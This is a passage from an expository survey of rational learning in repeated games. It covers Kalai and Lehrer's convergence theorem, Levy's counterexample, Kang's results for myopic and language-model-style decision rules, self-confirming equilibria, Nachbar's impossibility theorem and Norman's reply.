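When a player's forecasts are only nearly right, it is harder to construct a Nash equilibrium that produces similar play, because her deviation can make a rare history common, and her forecasts may be far off after such a history. Kalai and Lehrer's Proposition 1 shows that for every ε > 0 there is an η > 0 such that, for any subjective η-equilibrium, there is an ε-Nash equilibrium whose distribution over paths is ε-close to the one generated by the players' actual strategies.

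Combining this with the merging theorem gives their main result, Theorem 2. Suppose every player's strategy is a best response to her belief, and the true distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to every player's predictive distribution. Then for every ε > 0 and almost every path, there is a round after which the distribution of future play is always ε-close to that of some ε-Nash equilibrium of the repeated game. This closeness covers the whole infinite future, while a variant, Theorem 2*, uses a weaker kind that compares the two distributions only over a fixed number of upcoming rounds.

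The matching equilibrium can even be exact if play only has to be close to it in the near future. Sandroni proves this for the distance d, which gives little weight to the remote future. For every ε > 0 there is an η > 0 such that if players respond optimally to forecasts within η of the truth, their play is within ε of an exact Nash equilibrium.

The proof is by contradiction. If the claim were false for some ε, then for every m there would be a profile in which the forecasts are within 1/m of the truth but play is more than ε away from every Nash equilibrium. Strategies and reduced-form beliefs both consist of action probabilities after countably many histories, so some subsequence of these profiles has all its probabilities converging. In the limit, the forecasts equal the truth. Discounting makes expected payoffs continuous in the probabilities, so the limiting strategies are best responses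 to the limiting beliefs. The limit is therefore an exact subjective equilibrium, and the repair turns it into a Nash equilibrium with the same path distribution. But the path distributions of the profiles in the subsequence come arbitrarily close to this one, which contradicts the assumption that play is always more than ε away from every Nash equilibrium.

This argument needs only weak merging, so it also applies to the players in the earlier coordination example who never satisfied absolute continuity. But it does not show how accurate the forecasts must be for a given ε.

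### What the theorems leave open

The matching equilibrium may change from round to round, so Theorem 2 does not imply that the players settle on one equilibrium of the repeated game, let alone that they repeat one equilibrium of the stage game. For example, two people who want to meet but prefer different places might play an equilibrium of the repeated game in which they go to one place in odd rounds and to the other in even rounds.

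The outcome can also be a poor one. In Sandroni's coordination game, both players earn 2 if they play top and left, 1 if they play bottom and right, and 0 otherwise. Suppose player 1 initially thinks player 2 will play left with probability 1/4, and player 2 thinks the same about player 1 playing top. Player 1 then expects 2 × 1/4 = 0.5 from top and 1 × 3/4 = 0.75 from bottom, so she plays bottom. Player 2 plays right for the same reason. Each sees the other take the action they thought more likely, so they continue this way and earn 1 a round forever. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection and permanent cooperation are both consistent with the theorem.

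The theorem also compares paths of play, not strategies. The unconditional cooperators never adopt the grim trigger strategies that would make their behavior an equilibrium. If an outsider persuaded one of them to try defecting, the apparent stability would end at once.

Kalai and Lehrer left open whether play must approach exact equilibria in the strong sense, over the whole future at once. Levy (2014), in *Limits to Rational Learning*, showed with a six-player example that it need not. Players C and D each choose L or R and want to coordinate. Both earn 2 if they coordinate on L and 1 if they coordinate on R. The other four players also choose L or R. If D plays L, each of them earns 2 from L and nothing from R. If D plays R, a player who chooses R still earns nothing, but one who chooses L earns

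(probability that C plays L) − (product, over the other three, of each one's probability of L minus 1/2).

In most rounds everyone plays L. At rare, fixed times, C and D both play R. In the n-th such round, the others wrongly give a small probability δₙ³ to C playing L, and each of the four plays L with probability 1/2 + δₙ. The product is then also δₙ³, so each thinks L and R are equally good, and randomizing is optimal. But C never plays L in these rounds, so L loses δₙ³ on average. In an exact equilibrium, the four could not all play L with probability 1/2 + δₙ, since each would then strictly prefer R. Future rewards can't sustain this play either, because Levy puts so many rounds of L between these rare rounds that discounting makes any such reward negligible.

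The example works because a tiny error in beliefs supports a much larger shift in behavior. An error of one in a billion is enough for a shift of one in a thousand. Levy chooses the δₙ so that their cubes have a finite sum but their squares do not, for instance δₙ = 1/√(n + M) with a large M. The finite sum of cubes gives every belief a grain of truth. The infinite sum of squares means, by a version of Kakutani's theorem, that statistical evidence of the shifts accumulates without limit. For any exact equilibrium, some event about the infinite future has probability one under actual play and probability zero under that equilibrium, and this remains true after every round.

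The false belief about C can even be reasonable. In a second version of the game, there is a 1/2 probability that C is indifferent among all outcomes, in which case C would occasionally play L. The others' beliefs are now correct given what they know. But if C in fact has the original payoffs, play still stays as far as possible from every exact equilibrium of the true game.

This doesn't contradict Sandroni's result, because near-term play approaches an exact equilibrium as δₙ shrinks. In that equilibrium, the four players toss fair coins in the rare rounds.

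| How play is compared | Approximate Nash equilibrium | Exact Nash equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Near future | Yes, given weak merging | Yes, given weak merging (Sandroni) |
| Whole future at once | Yes, given absolute continuity (Kalai and Lehrer) | Not always, even with a grain of truth (Levy) |

Levy stresses that the example depends on precisely chosen payoffs and leaves open whether such failures occur in more than a negligible set of games. The players' losses in the example are also tiny, so it matters more for the theory than for anyone's choice of strategy.

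### Players who look one round ahead

A *myopic* player cares only about the current round, so accurate forecasts of the opponent's next action are enough for her to play nearly optimally. If stage-game payoffs lie between 0 and 1, and the probability she assigns to every event involving that action is within η of the true probability, then her estimate of each of her own actions' expected payoffs is off by at most η. She may overrate the action that looks best by η and underrate the one that is best by η, so she loses at most 2η by choosing the one that looks best. Once every player's forecasts are within ε/2 of the truth, the probabilities with which they choose their actions form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

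Myopic players who learn to predict each other thus play a stage-game equilibrium in every late round, up to a small error, though the equilibrium may differ from round to round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only such equilibrium is mutual defection. The grim trigger cannot sustain cooperation between these players because it deters only players who take later rounds into account.

Kang extends this result to two decision rules meant to resemble how language models choose. The first is a one-round version of posterior-sampling best response, in which the player draws an entry from her menu as before but chooses the action that is best against it in the current round. Theorem 5.9 states that if all players do this, their choices eventually form an ε-Nash equilibrium of the stage game. The theorem assumes that the true strategy is on each player's menu, and that all posterior weight eventually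 goes to entries that give each of her actions the same expected payoff in the current round as the true strategy does.

This assumption is far easier to satisfy than the corresponding one for players who plan ahead. After a history of cooperation, "always cooperate", tit-for-tat and the grim trigger all prescribe cooperation next, so a myopic player does not need to tell them apart. If the menu is finite, and its entries and the true strategy are all deterministic, the second part of the assumption follows from the first, because the entries that are never refuted eventually predict every action correctly.

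The second rule is *social chain of thought*, a method for prompting language models introduced by Akata and colleagues. The player predicts the opponent's most likely next action and chooses the best reply to it. That reply may not be the best one given the probabilities of all the opponent's actions. Suppose a player earns 1 for matching an opponent on A, 3 for matching on B, and 0 for failing to match, and the opponent plays A with probability 0.6. The rule chooses A, which earns 0.6 on average, although B would earn 1.2.

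The problem disappears if everyone uses the rule and breaks ties in a fixed way, because then nobody randomizes and the true probability of the next action is always 0 or 1. If a player learns to predict the path of play, the probability she gives to the action that comes next goes to 1. Once it exceeds 1/2, that action is her single prediction, and her reply to it is exactly right. In Theorem 5.11, Kang concludes that if every player learns to predict, play is an exact Nash equilibrium of the stage game from some round on. The equilibrium must be pure, since no one randomizes. So in a game without a pure equilibrium, such as matching pennies, at least one of these players must fail to learn to predict.

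### Players who optimize only in the long run

Kalai and Lehrer assume that players choose optimally from the first round. Norman requires only that choices be within ε of optimal in every round. Kang requires even less. For every ε > 0, with probability one, there must be some round after which the player's strategy for the rest of the game is within ε of a best response to her belief, but her play before that round is unrestricted.

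By Theorem 5.3, if all players satisfy this condition and all learn to predict the path of play, then for every ε > 0 and almost every path there is a round after which play stays within ε, in the distance d, of an ε-Nash equilibrium of the continuation game. The proof uses the two conditions to obtain a subjective equilibrium with small errors in forecasts and choices, then finds a nearby Nash equilibrium. Sandroni's limiting argument would give an exact equilibrium here too, since both kinds of error vanish in the limit.

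The conclusion only concerns late rounds, so early mistakes don't affect it. But they can determine which equilibrium the players reach. For example, a player who mistakenly defects once against the grim trigger will learn to predict permanent defection and respond to it correctly. The theorem applies to her as it would have if she had kept cooperating.

Kang excludes a class of games, identified by Norman, in which learning and optimizing conflict. This exclusion affects whether players can satisfy the two conditions, but the step from the conditions to equilibrium does not depend on it.

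Corollary 5.4 applies the theorem to players who use posterior-sampling best response over the whole continuation game. It relies on the demanding assumption from the section on finite menus that all posterior weight eventually goes to entries against which every plan earns the same as against the opponent's true strategy. This assumption is stronger than the theorem needs. If a player puts weight β on the other entries, then with probability 1 − β she draws an equivalent entry and chooses a plan that is optimal against her opponent's true strategy. When payoffs lie between 0 and 1, she therefore loses at most β on average against that strategy, including its responses to deviations. If all players carry out their plans, their actual strategies already form an approximate Nash equilibrium without repair. The unconditional cooperators who believe in grim triggers violate the assumption.

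The corollary's other assumption, that players carry out the plans they select, seems less important. If a player instead draws a new plan each round, each draw lowers her expected value by at most β compared with continuing optimally, so her total discounted loss is at most β/(1 − δ). With δ = 0.9 and β = 0.01, this bound is 0.1, and it goes to zero as β does. The requirement that the menu contain the opponent's true strategy is still the hard one to satisfy.

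### Unknown payoffs

The repair works because a player's mistake is about someone else's strategy, which we can change to match her belief. Changing that strategy would not make a mistaken belief about her own payoffs true.

The standard example is the *bandit problem*, in which a player chooses between two slot machines each round. Machine A always pays 0.5. Machine B pays 1 or nothing, and she thinks its probability of winning is equally likely to be 0.8 or 0.2. In fact it is 0.8. Each win on B multiplies her odds in favor of 0.8 by 4, and each loss divides them by 4. With a discount factor of 0.9, her optimal plan is to start with B and switch permanently to A if losses ever outnumber wins by two.

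Even though B is the better machine, this happens with probability (0.2/0.8)² = 1/16. She then gives the good version a weight of 1/17 and expects B to pay only 0.235 a round. She plays A forever, and her forecasts of what she will see are perfect. Her belief had a grain of truth and her plan was optimal, but she earns 0.5 a round when she could earn 0.8. No repair can turn this into a Nash equilibrium of the true game, because her payoff from B is part of the game.

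Theorem 6.6 in Kang extends the convergence result to players who must learn their own payoffs from noisy observations. Play again leads to an ε-Nash equilibrium of the true game, but the theorem assumes that each player's strategy eventually becomes nearly optimal given her *true* average payoffs. The bandit player fails this condition with probability 1/16.

A player who samples her hypotheses does better here than one who optimizes. With a weight of 1/17 on the good version, she draws it about once in 17 rounds and goes back to B. Her posterior does not change while she plays A, so she is certain to draw the good version again and never gives B up for good. She therefore collects unlimited evidence about B and learns the truth. Sampling helps her because trying B again loses little payoff and does no lasting harm, unlike a defection against the grim trigger.

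### Imperfect monitoring

So far, every player has seen everyone's actions. Suppose instead that player 1 chooses between a safe action, which pays 1 and tells her nothing about player 2's choice, and a risky one, which pays 2 if he plays R and nothing if he plays L, and thus reveals what he did. Player 2 earns 1 from R and nothing from L, whatever she does, so he always plays R. She gives 95% to "always L" and 5% to "always R". With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the risky action once is worth

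0.1 × (0.05 × 2) + 0.9 × (0.05 × 2 + 0.95 × 1) = 0.955,

which is less than the 1 she gets for certain. So she plays safe forever and never finds out. In every Nash equilibrium of this game, player 2 plays R and player 1 takes the risky action and earns 2. Under perfect monitoring she would have learned the truth after one round.

Her behavior is part of a *self-confirming equilibrium*, in which each player responds optimally to beliefs that correctly predict what that player observes. Fudenberg and Levine introduced the term in 1993. In *Strong Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Repeated Games with Imperfect Feedback*, Battigalli and Bordoli (2022) trace the idea to Battigalli's "conjectural equilibrium" of 1987 and treat Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium as another name for it. When players see all actions, they can only be wrong about what would happen off the path,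 and the repair can remove those errors. Here player 1 is wrong about what player 2 is doing in every round. Changing his strategy to fit her belief would change the path and make him play an action that is bad for him.

One might object that player 1 should not expect L if she knows player 2's payoffs. Battigalli and Bordoli incorporate this objection by assuming that players keep believing that the others are rational, and that the others believe the same of them, as long as this is consistent with what they have observed. The players also satisfy an "observational grain of truth": after some date, each gives positive probability to what she will actually observe from then on. If these players are impatient, they end up in self-confirming equilibria of the one-period game with beliefs compatible with this reasoning, though the equilibrium may differ from one period to the next. For players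 who care about the future, the corresponding result concerns self-confirming equilibria of the whole continuation game.

This rationality assumption rules out the mistake in the example, but not every similar mistake. If player 2 earned the same from L and R, player 1 could believe him rational and still expect him to play L forever.

### Correlated beliefs about several opponents

With three or more players, the repair can fail even under perfect monitoring. Suppose players 2 and 3 each choose H or T, and player 1 chooses X or Y. Player 1 loses 1 if she chooses X and the others both choose T, or if she chooses Y and they both choose H. Otherwise she earns 1. The payoffs of players 2 and 3 never vary, so anything they do is optimal.

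Players 2 and 3 in fact always choose T, and player 1 repeats the cycle Y, Y, X, which earns her 1, 1 and −1. She could avoid the loss by always playing Y. But she believes that if she ever left the cycle, players 2 and 3 would start following a shared secret list of H's and T's that she cannot predict. They would then always match each other, and X and Y would each win half the time, averaging zero. With a discount factor of 0.9, the cycle is worth 0.26 to her even when the losing round comes next, while leaving it then would be worth only 0.1. She therefore stays in the cycle, and all her forecasts are right.

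No Nash equilibrium has this path. In a Nash equilibrium she knows the others' strategies, and given the history, they choose independently. If they play H with probabilities p and q, both choose H with probability pq and both choose T with probability (1 − p)(1 − q). The smaller of these is at most 1/4, so in every round one of her two actions earns at least 3/4 − 1/4 = 0.5 on average. Her cycle is never worth more than about 0.40, so she would gain by deviating. The punishment she fears would require players 2 and 3 to coordinate in secret, which they can't do if they choose independently.

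Kalai and Lehrer rule this out by describing each player's belief as a separate strategy for each opponent. A belief that starts out independent across opponents stays independent under learning, because the likelihood of a history is a product with one factor for each opponent. Kang's theorem covers any number of agents and also requires independent beliefs when there are more than two.

### Long finite games

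Sandroni and Werlang (1995), in *A comment on 'Rational learning lead to nash equilibrium'*, showed that a very long finite game need not behave like an infinite one. In a long finite game, players can satisfy absolute continuity and respond optimally to their beliefs without ever approximating a Nash equilibrium. This is possible because absolute continuity requires less in a finite game, where it only ensures that players can apply Bayes' rule. In an infinite game, it also restricts beliefs about events that no one could observe in finite time.

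For example, suppose player 1 earns 3 if both players choose A, 2 if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Player 2 earns 1 from B and nothing from A, so he always plays B. Player 1 is certain that player 2 tosses a fair coin each round. She expects to earn 1.5 from A and 1 from B, so she plays A in every round and earns nothing when she could earn 2 by playing B.

If the game lasts N rounds, she gives his actual sequence of choices a probability of 2⁻ᴺ. This is positive, so absolute continuity holds, and her belief contains a grain of truth. But a grain of that size only limits her total forecast error to N ln 2, or ln 2 a round, and her error equals that limit. In the infinite game, she would give "B forever" a probability of zero, so absolute continuity would fail.

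Sandroni's *Does rational learning lead to Nash equilibrium in finitely repeated games?* (1998) proposed a condition called *asymptotic continuity*, which is equivalent to absolute continuity in infinite games and also ensures convergence to Nash equilibrium in long finite ones. Elsewhere, Sandroni uses an equivalent form of absolute continuity that suggests how such a condition can work. It requires that whenever the probabilities a player assigns to a sequence of events go to zero, the true probabilities of those events also go to zero. A similar requirement, applied to a series of ever longer games, excludes the player in the example, because her probability for "B in all N rounds" goes to zero as N grows, while the true probability is always 1.

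## Whether optimising players can learn to predict each other

The convergence theorems assume that players respond optimally to their beliefs and that their forecasts become accurate. Either condition is easy to meet on its own, since every belief has a best response, and a player who lists a few simple strategies her opponent might use can learn to predict an opponent who uses one of them. But an optimizing player acts on what she learns, so her own strategy is often more complicated than any on her list. When it is, an opponent with a similar list will not have included her strategy.

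### No belief can learn everything

A broader belief helps only up to a point, because whatever player 1 believes, she cannot learn to predict an opponent who always takes the action she thinks less likely. *Belief Learning* traces this argument to 1985 papers by David Oakes and Philip Dawid.

Suppose player 1 believes that player 2 plays L with some fixed probability, and initially considers every value of it equally likely. After c L's in t rounds, her forecast of L is then (c + 1)/(t + 2). Player 2 plays L whenever this forecast is at most 1/2, and R otherwise. Her forecasts are 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5, 1/2, 4/7 and so on, while he simply alternates between L and R, starting with L. Her forecast is off by at least 1/2 in every round.

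She could learn to predict him by giving half of her prior weight to "alternate, starting with L". But that changes her forecasts, and she would then fail to predict a different opponent who plays R, L and then L, R, L, R forever.

Dawid observed, as Nachbar summarizes it, that a Bayesian who considers a rich set of processes possible ends up with a forecasting rule more complicated than any of them. A statistician can usually ignore this because data rarely come from someone trying to defeat the forecast, but in a game like matching pennies, the opponent has a strong incentive to defeat it.

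### Nachbar's theorem

Player 1's belief must therefore leave out some strategies. Nachbar asks whether the belief can still allow for what an optimizing opponent would do. Let S₂ be the set of strategies that player 1 allows for, and S₁ the set that player 2 allows for. Nachbar would like these sets to have three properties.

- *Learnability*: if the players use any f₁ in S₁ and any f₂ in S₂, the forecasts of both become accurate. Almost weak merging, which allows bad forecasts in a vanishing share of rounds, is enough.
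- *Richness*, which Nachbar calls CS, for "caution and symmetry", has two parts. There is a number ξ > 0 such that for every f in one of the sets, the same set contains a deterministic strategy whose every action has probability above ξ under f. And for every deterministic s₁ in S₁ and every function γ from player 1's actions to player 2's, S₂ contains a deterministic s₂ that plays s₂(h) = γ(s₁(h)) in all but a vanishing share of rounds when s₁ and s₂ meet. The same holds with the players' roles reversed.
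- *Best-response consistency*: for every ε > 0, S₁ contains a strategy that is within ε of a best response to player 1's belief after every history she considers possible, and S₂ contains one for player 2.

The richness condition is meant to prevent players from starting with beliefs that already fit each other. If player 1 thinks player 2 might follow some rule, she should also allow for the same rule with its actions relabeled, since relabeling would take only a few more lines of code. Any standard limit on complexity gives rich sets, as long as it is the same for both players. Even the set {always H, always T} is rich. A set containing only the fair-coin strategy is not rich, because the first part of the condition also requires a deterministic strategy.

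If all three properties held, each player could choose a best response that the other player allows for, and both would learn to predict the path of play. Caution and optimisation would then be enough to lead to equilibrium.

Nachbar proved in 1997 that this hope fails in many games, and strengthened the result in 2005. The theorem has two parts. If neither player has a weakly dominant action (one that is at least as good as any other, whatever the opponent does), the three properties cannot hold together when the players are sufficiently impatient. And they cannot hold together at any discount factor if, for each player, M is less than m, where for player 1

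M₁ = max over a₁ of [min over a₂ of u₁(a₁, a₂)],

m₁ = min over α₂ of [max over a₁ of u₁(a₁, α₂)].

The *pure maxmin*, M₁, is the highest payoff player 1 can guarantee herself with an action that player 2 foresees. The *minmax*, m₁, is the lowest payoff player 2 can hold her to when she knows the probabilities, α₂, with which he chooses his actions. The class MM consists of games with M < m for both players, including matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors, battle of the sexes and many coordination games. In the loose wording of the published version's abstract, players in these games whose anticipated strategies are learnable and rich do not anticipate any of each other's best responses.

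Neither part applies to the prisoner's dilemma. Defection is dominant, so "always defect" is a best response for an impatient player whatever she believes, and it belongs to any sensible set of strategies. For patient players, M and m are both 0, so the condition M < m fails. Nachbar did not determine whether that condition is needed.

### The evil twin

The proof depends on what Nachbar calls an *evil twin*. A strategy f₂ is an evil twin of f₁ if player 1, after learning to predict the path that f₁ and f₂ generate, would find that f₁ is no longer close to optimal.

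Each deterministic strategy s₁ in S₁ has a twin, which in each round takes the action that is worst for player 1 given what s₁ prescribes. In matching pennies, where player 1 wins 1 if the two actions match and loses 1 otherwise, the twin always mismatches player 1's action. The proof then has four steps.

1. The twin is a relabeling of s₁, so S₂ contains it by richness.
2. By learnability, player 1 would learn to predict the path if player 2 used it. Along that path she earns at most M₁ in every round, and she comes to expect this.
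3. An optimizing player always expects at least m₁ per round, because she can choose the best action against her forecast.
4. Since M₁ is less than m₁, s₁ is not within ε of a best response when ε is small.

For example, suppose player 1 has a discount factor of 0.9 and gives probability 0.999 to the mismatch in each of the next 50 rounds. Even if she wins in every round in which her forecast could be wrong, and in every round after the fiftieth, she expects an average payoff of at most −0.89. She could expect at least 0 by playing the best action against each forecast. The proof requires only one moment when her forecasts are this good, so it holds even if they are often bad.

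Randomizing makes a player harder to exploit. A player who tosses a fair coin in matching pennies averages 0 against anyone, so no twin can push her below the minmax. But she could do better against an opponent she has learned to predict. If randomizing were exactly optimal, every action she might take would also have to be optimal, and so would the deterministic strategy that must be in the same set under the richness condition. Nachbar shows that if the random strategy is within ε of optimal, the deterministic one is within ε/[(1 − δ)ξ]. For a fair coin and δ = 0.9, this is about 20ε. So if tossing the coin were within 0.04 of optimal, "always H" would be within 0.8, which the argument above rules out. Nachbar's 1997 paper had left open whether players could avoid the problem by both randomizing and optimizing only approximately, and his 2005 paper showed that they can't.

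For impatient players the proof uses a different twin, who takes the action that makes player 1 regret her current action most.

### Longer memory does not help

Suppose the two players in matching pennies each think the other chooses H with some fixed probability, and initially regard all values of that probability as equally likely. The fixed-probability strategies are learnable and rich. If player 1, who wins by matching, always plays H while player 2 always plays T, then after eight rounds her forecast of T is 0.9. She now expects −0.8 from H and 0.8 from T, so always playing H is not optimal. Always playing T fails in the same way against a player who always plays H, and tossing a coin has an expected payoff of 0 when the better action offers 0.8. Her best response is to play whichever action player 2 has used more often, which is not a fixed-probability strategy. If both players optimize,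 each responds to the history while being sure that the other ignores it.

Nachbar's 1997 paper gives an example with two optimising players in repeated matching pennies, where player 1 wins if their choices match and player 2 wins if they differ. Each believes the other either tosses a coin every round, always plays H or always plays T, and gives all three some probability. Suppose both play H in round 1, and each then settles on the best reply to that move, so player 1 keeps playing H and player 2 plays T from then on. Player 2 correctly predicts H with growing confidence. Player 1 has seen one H and one T after round 2, which rules out both constant strategies, so she is certain that player 2 tosses a coin. H and T now seem equally good to her, and she keeps playing H. She loses every round from the second on, and from the third on her forecast stays at 1/2 even though player 2 always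 plays T. The only equilibrium of this game has both players tossing coins, but a player who gives any probability to the constant strategies expects to do better by trying to detect them.

The result is the same if the players allow for more complicated opponents. Suppose player 1 allows for every strategy that depends only on the last round, and considers copying player 2's previous action. A twin who always mismatches her would have to play the opposite of his own previous action, alternating between H and T. Alternating also depends only on the last round, so she would learn to predict it and want to stop copying.

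The same goes for memories of k rounds. With two actions each, there are 4ᵏ possible records of the last k rounds, and player 1 has to learn how player 2 behaves after each of them. To respond well, she must keep counts for each record over the whole game, which takes more than k rounds of memory. Player 2's strategy could defeat hers only if it kept the same counts, and she has ruled that out. If she allows for a longer memory, her best response needs one that is longer still. Making one player more sophisticated doesn't help either. Nachbar notes that best-response consistency also fails if one player's set contains the strategies that finite automata can carry out and the other's contains all those that computer programs can, provided the beliefs make these sets learnable.

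### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem limits how one can construct beliefs, but it does not imply that play fails to reach equilibrium. Nachbar's 1997 paper claims only that failure cannot be ruled out, and *Belief Learning* stresses that convergence doesn't require best-response consistency. Play converges if the players' best responses generate a path that both learn to predict, even if neither player allowed for the other's strategy.

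In Sandroni's example, the players coordinate on top and left in every round, although each is certain that the other acts with a fixed probability and both actually follow rules that depend on the history. Norman points out that even in matching pennies, a version of fictitious play with some randomness in the players' choices converges to an approximate equilibrium, although the optimal play is not of the kind the players expect from each other.

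Nachbar also accepts that the richness condition may be too strong. It does not depend on payoffs, and a better theory of prudent beliefs might use them to exclude some strategies. *Belief Learning* reports that if players form their beliefs without regard to each other's payoffs, there are always some games in which no pair of best responses generates a path that both learn to predict.

### Norman's reply

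Norman starts from a coordination game in which the evil twin harms himself as well.

| | Player 2 plays H | Player 2 plays T |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 plays H** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| **Player 1 plays T** | 1, 1 | 0, 0 |

If player 1 always plays H, her twin always plays H too, and both earn nothing forever. If he had learned to predict her, he would switch to T. Nachbar's learnability condition still requires player 1 to be able to predict him. Norman argues that she only needs to predict opponents who are also optimising.

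Norman proposes replacing learnability with *optimizing learnability*. If S₁ and S₂ are best-response consistent, and f₁ and f₂ are near-optimal strategies in them, the players only have to learn to predict the path that f₁ and f₂ generate. By Norman's Theorem 1, if they learn this and play approximate best responses, their play eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium in the way described in the previous section.

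To see where the conflict persists, Norman replaces the twin with an "evil genius", who hurts player 1 while choosing his own best reply. The pure maxmin then becomes

M₁* = max over a₁ of [min over a₂ in BR₂(a₁) of u₁(a₁, a₂)],

where BR₂(a₁) contains player 2's best replies to a₁ in the stage game. Games with M* < m for both players form the class MM*.

In matching pennies, player 2's best reply to H is T and his best reply to T is H. Both give player 1 a payoff of −1, so M₁* = −1. The minmax is 0, because player 2 can hold her to 0 by tossing a coin. In the coordination game, his best reply to H is T, which gives her 2, and his best reply to T gives her 1, so M₁* = 2. If player 2 plays H with probability p, player 1 earns 2(1 − p) from H and p from T. The larger of these is smallest at p = 2/3, where both equal 2/3, so the minmax is 2/3.

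| Game | Minmax m | Pure maxmin M | Modified maxmin M* | In MM? | In MM*? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching pennies | 0 | −1 | −1 | Yes | Yes |
| Norman's coordination game | 2/3 | 0 | 2 | Yes | No |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 0 | 0 | No | No |

Norman's Proposition 1 shows that the conflict persists in MM* games if the players are sufficiently impatient. For some ε > 0, no beliefs make a rich pair of sets best-response consistent to within ε while letting the players predict the path of near-optimal deterministic strategies. In matching pennies, if both players know what the other will do next, one of them must be making a mistake, because player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to mismatch. A corollary extends the conflict to any discount factor, and to all MM games, if near-optimal play always gives every action positive probability. Every history can then occur, so restricting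 attention to the paths of optimising play excludes no histories. The difficulty with mixed equilibria therefore remains, which agrees with a result by Dean Foster and Peyton Young on games with slightly random payoffs.

### Two coordination examples

Norman's Proposition 2 concerns coordination games in which a pair of actions is an equilibrium if and only if both players choose the same action. Each player has a uniform prior over the strategies that depend on at most the last κ rounds. Norman calls this "dumb" learning because the prior doesn't depend on payoffs. According to the proposition, if κ is large enough, the set of these strategies is best-response consistent to within ε/2 and satisfies optimizing learnability.

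The proof builds on a pair of strategies in which both players repeat their actions after a match and choose at random after a mismatch. With two equally likely actions, they match with probability 1/2 each time they randomize, so the chance that they are still mismatched after ten rounds is 1 in 1,024. Once they match, they stay matched, and each becomes increasingly certain of the other's next action.

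However, the proposition cannot be correct as stated when ε is small. Norman defines best-response consistency as Nachbar does, so a strategy must be near-optimal after every history that the player considers possible. A uniform prior makes every finite history possible, including long runs of mismatches. Under this prior, the strategies with memory κ are learnable in Nachbar's stronger sense, and they form a rich set. Many coordination games are in MM, and for these Nachbar's theorem implies that the set contains no near-optimal strategy. In one such game, with two actions and a payoff of 1 for matching and 0 for mismatching, the proof of the theorem rules out any ε below (1 − δ)/4, which is 0.025 at δ = 0.9, however large κ is. Norman anticipates this objection and replies that runs of mismatches have probability zero under the players' actual strategies and eventually low probability under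 their beliefs, but the definition makes no exception for unlikely histories.

A weaker version does hold. Kang requires players to be nearly optimal only from some round on, and only along the path they follow. If all matches give the same payoff, the repeat-after-a-match strategies meet this requirement, since players who are almost sure to keep matching can't expect a higher payoff. Meeting it is enough for the step to equilibrium.

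Norman's other example comes from Sandroni's work on "principled players". Sandroni showed that in two-action coordination games with one outcome that is best for both players, such as the game in the table, cooperating in every round is optimal for some discount factors and some beliefs in the other's "strict reciprocity". Each player then grows confident that the other will keep cooperating.

For a similar belief, suppose player 1 thinks that after t rounds, in c of which she played H, player 2 plays T with probability (c + 1)/(t + 2). If she plays H in every round, her forecasts of T are 1/2, 2/3, 3/4 and so on, and her expected payoff in each round is twice the forecast. No other plan could earn her more in any round, because neither of player 2's actions can have a probability above (t + 1)/(t + 2) after t rounds. Always playing H is therefore an exact best response at any discount factor.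 If player 2 holds the corresponding belief about her, he always plays T, and both players' forecasts converge to the truth.

In this example, best-response consistency holds exactly, even when the rich sets contain only "always H" and "always T". But player 1's forecast depends only on her own past actions. If player 2 always played H, player 1 would predict T with growing confidence and be wrong every time. Norman's condition permits this error because an optimising player 2 with the matching belief would never play H in every period.

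### Whether Norman's condition assumes coordination

Norman has a good case against Nachbar's learnability condition, because a player need not prepare for an opponent who forever passes up payoffs that he knows he could have. But the condition also tied the players' beliefs to the sets S₁ and S₂ in Nachbar's theorem. This was useful because a player who must be able to predict everything in a rich set has to have a broad belief.

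Optimizing learnability removes this link. Let S₁ and S₂ contain all strategies, which makes them as rich as possible. Suppose that in the coordination game player 1 is certain that player 2 always plays T, and player 2 is certain that player 1 always plays H. Their best responses are in the sets, and they predict each other perfectly from the first round. All of Norman's conditions hold, although the players simply started in equilibrium. Nachbar introduced richness to exclude this case, but richness no longer excludes it under Norman's condition.

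So each example has to be judged by the beliefs it uses. The uniform prior assumes no agreement between the players, but the result depends on which near-optimal strategies they choose. Suppose each player gets 1 if they both choose A or both choose B, and 0 otherwise. At the start, each thinks the other is equally likely to choose A or B, so either action is optimal. Player 1 starts with A and player 2 with B, and from then on player 2 uses player 1's strategy with the players and the labels swapped. This swap doesn't change the game or the uniform prior, so if player 1's strategy is an exact best response and their discount factors are equal, player 2's strategy is one too. The swap also doesn't change a history that consists only of mismatches. After any such history, player 2 therefore takes the opposite action from player 1, and they mismatch again. They get 0 in every period, whatever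 κ and the discount factor are.

This failure depends on perfect symmetry, and a small difference between the players could end it. But it shows that Proposition 2, even when weakened, guarantees only that some suitable pair of strategies exists, not that optimizing players will choose it.

The belief in reciprocity helps players predict each other only if both have the same outcome in mind. In Sandroni's games, one outcome is best for both players, which gives them a reason to focus on it. In battle of the sexes, each player could hold such a belief about their own favorite place. Each would then go there every evening, increasingly certain that the other was about to come.

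Nachbar saw this difficulty in 1997. He explained in a footnote that requiring a player to predict only the paths of the strategy she chooses would take a model that jointly determines her choice and what she can predict, which he tried to avoid. Norman shows that learning and optimising are compatible in games where Nachbar's conditions conflict. But the compatibility comes from beliefs and choices that are already consistent with each other, and Nachbar wanted to explain how they become consistent.

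### Whether on-path prediction avoids the problem

Kang argues that accurate forecasts along the realized path alone are enough for convergence, and that absolute continuity provides them, "bypassing Nachbar's impossibility". Kang attributes Nachbar's result to requiring players to learn and respond optimally on all possible continuation paths.

But Nachbar's learnability is already about the path of play. For each pair of strategies in the sets, the players must learn to predict the path that pair generates, but they may be wrong forever about everything else. Norman required this for fewer pairs. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem also needed accurate forecasts only along the realized path, and Nachbar accepted that theorem and built on it. The open question was how optimizing players could come to hold beliefs that satisfy absolute continuity with respect to each other's actual play.

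Kang assumes, rather than proves, that optimising players can learn to predict each other. Assumption 2 is absolute continuity itself, and for players who sample from their beliefs, Assumption 3 requires the opponent's true strategy to be among those they consider. Given these assumptions, the convergence theorem is valid and does not conflict with Nachbar's, but it does not help answer Nachbar's question.

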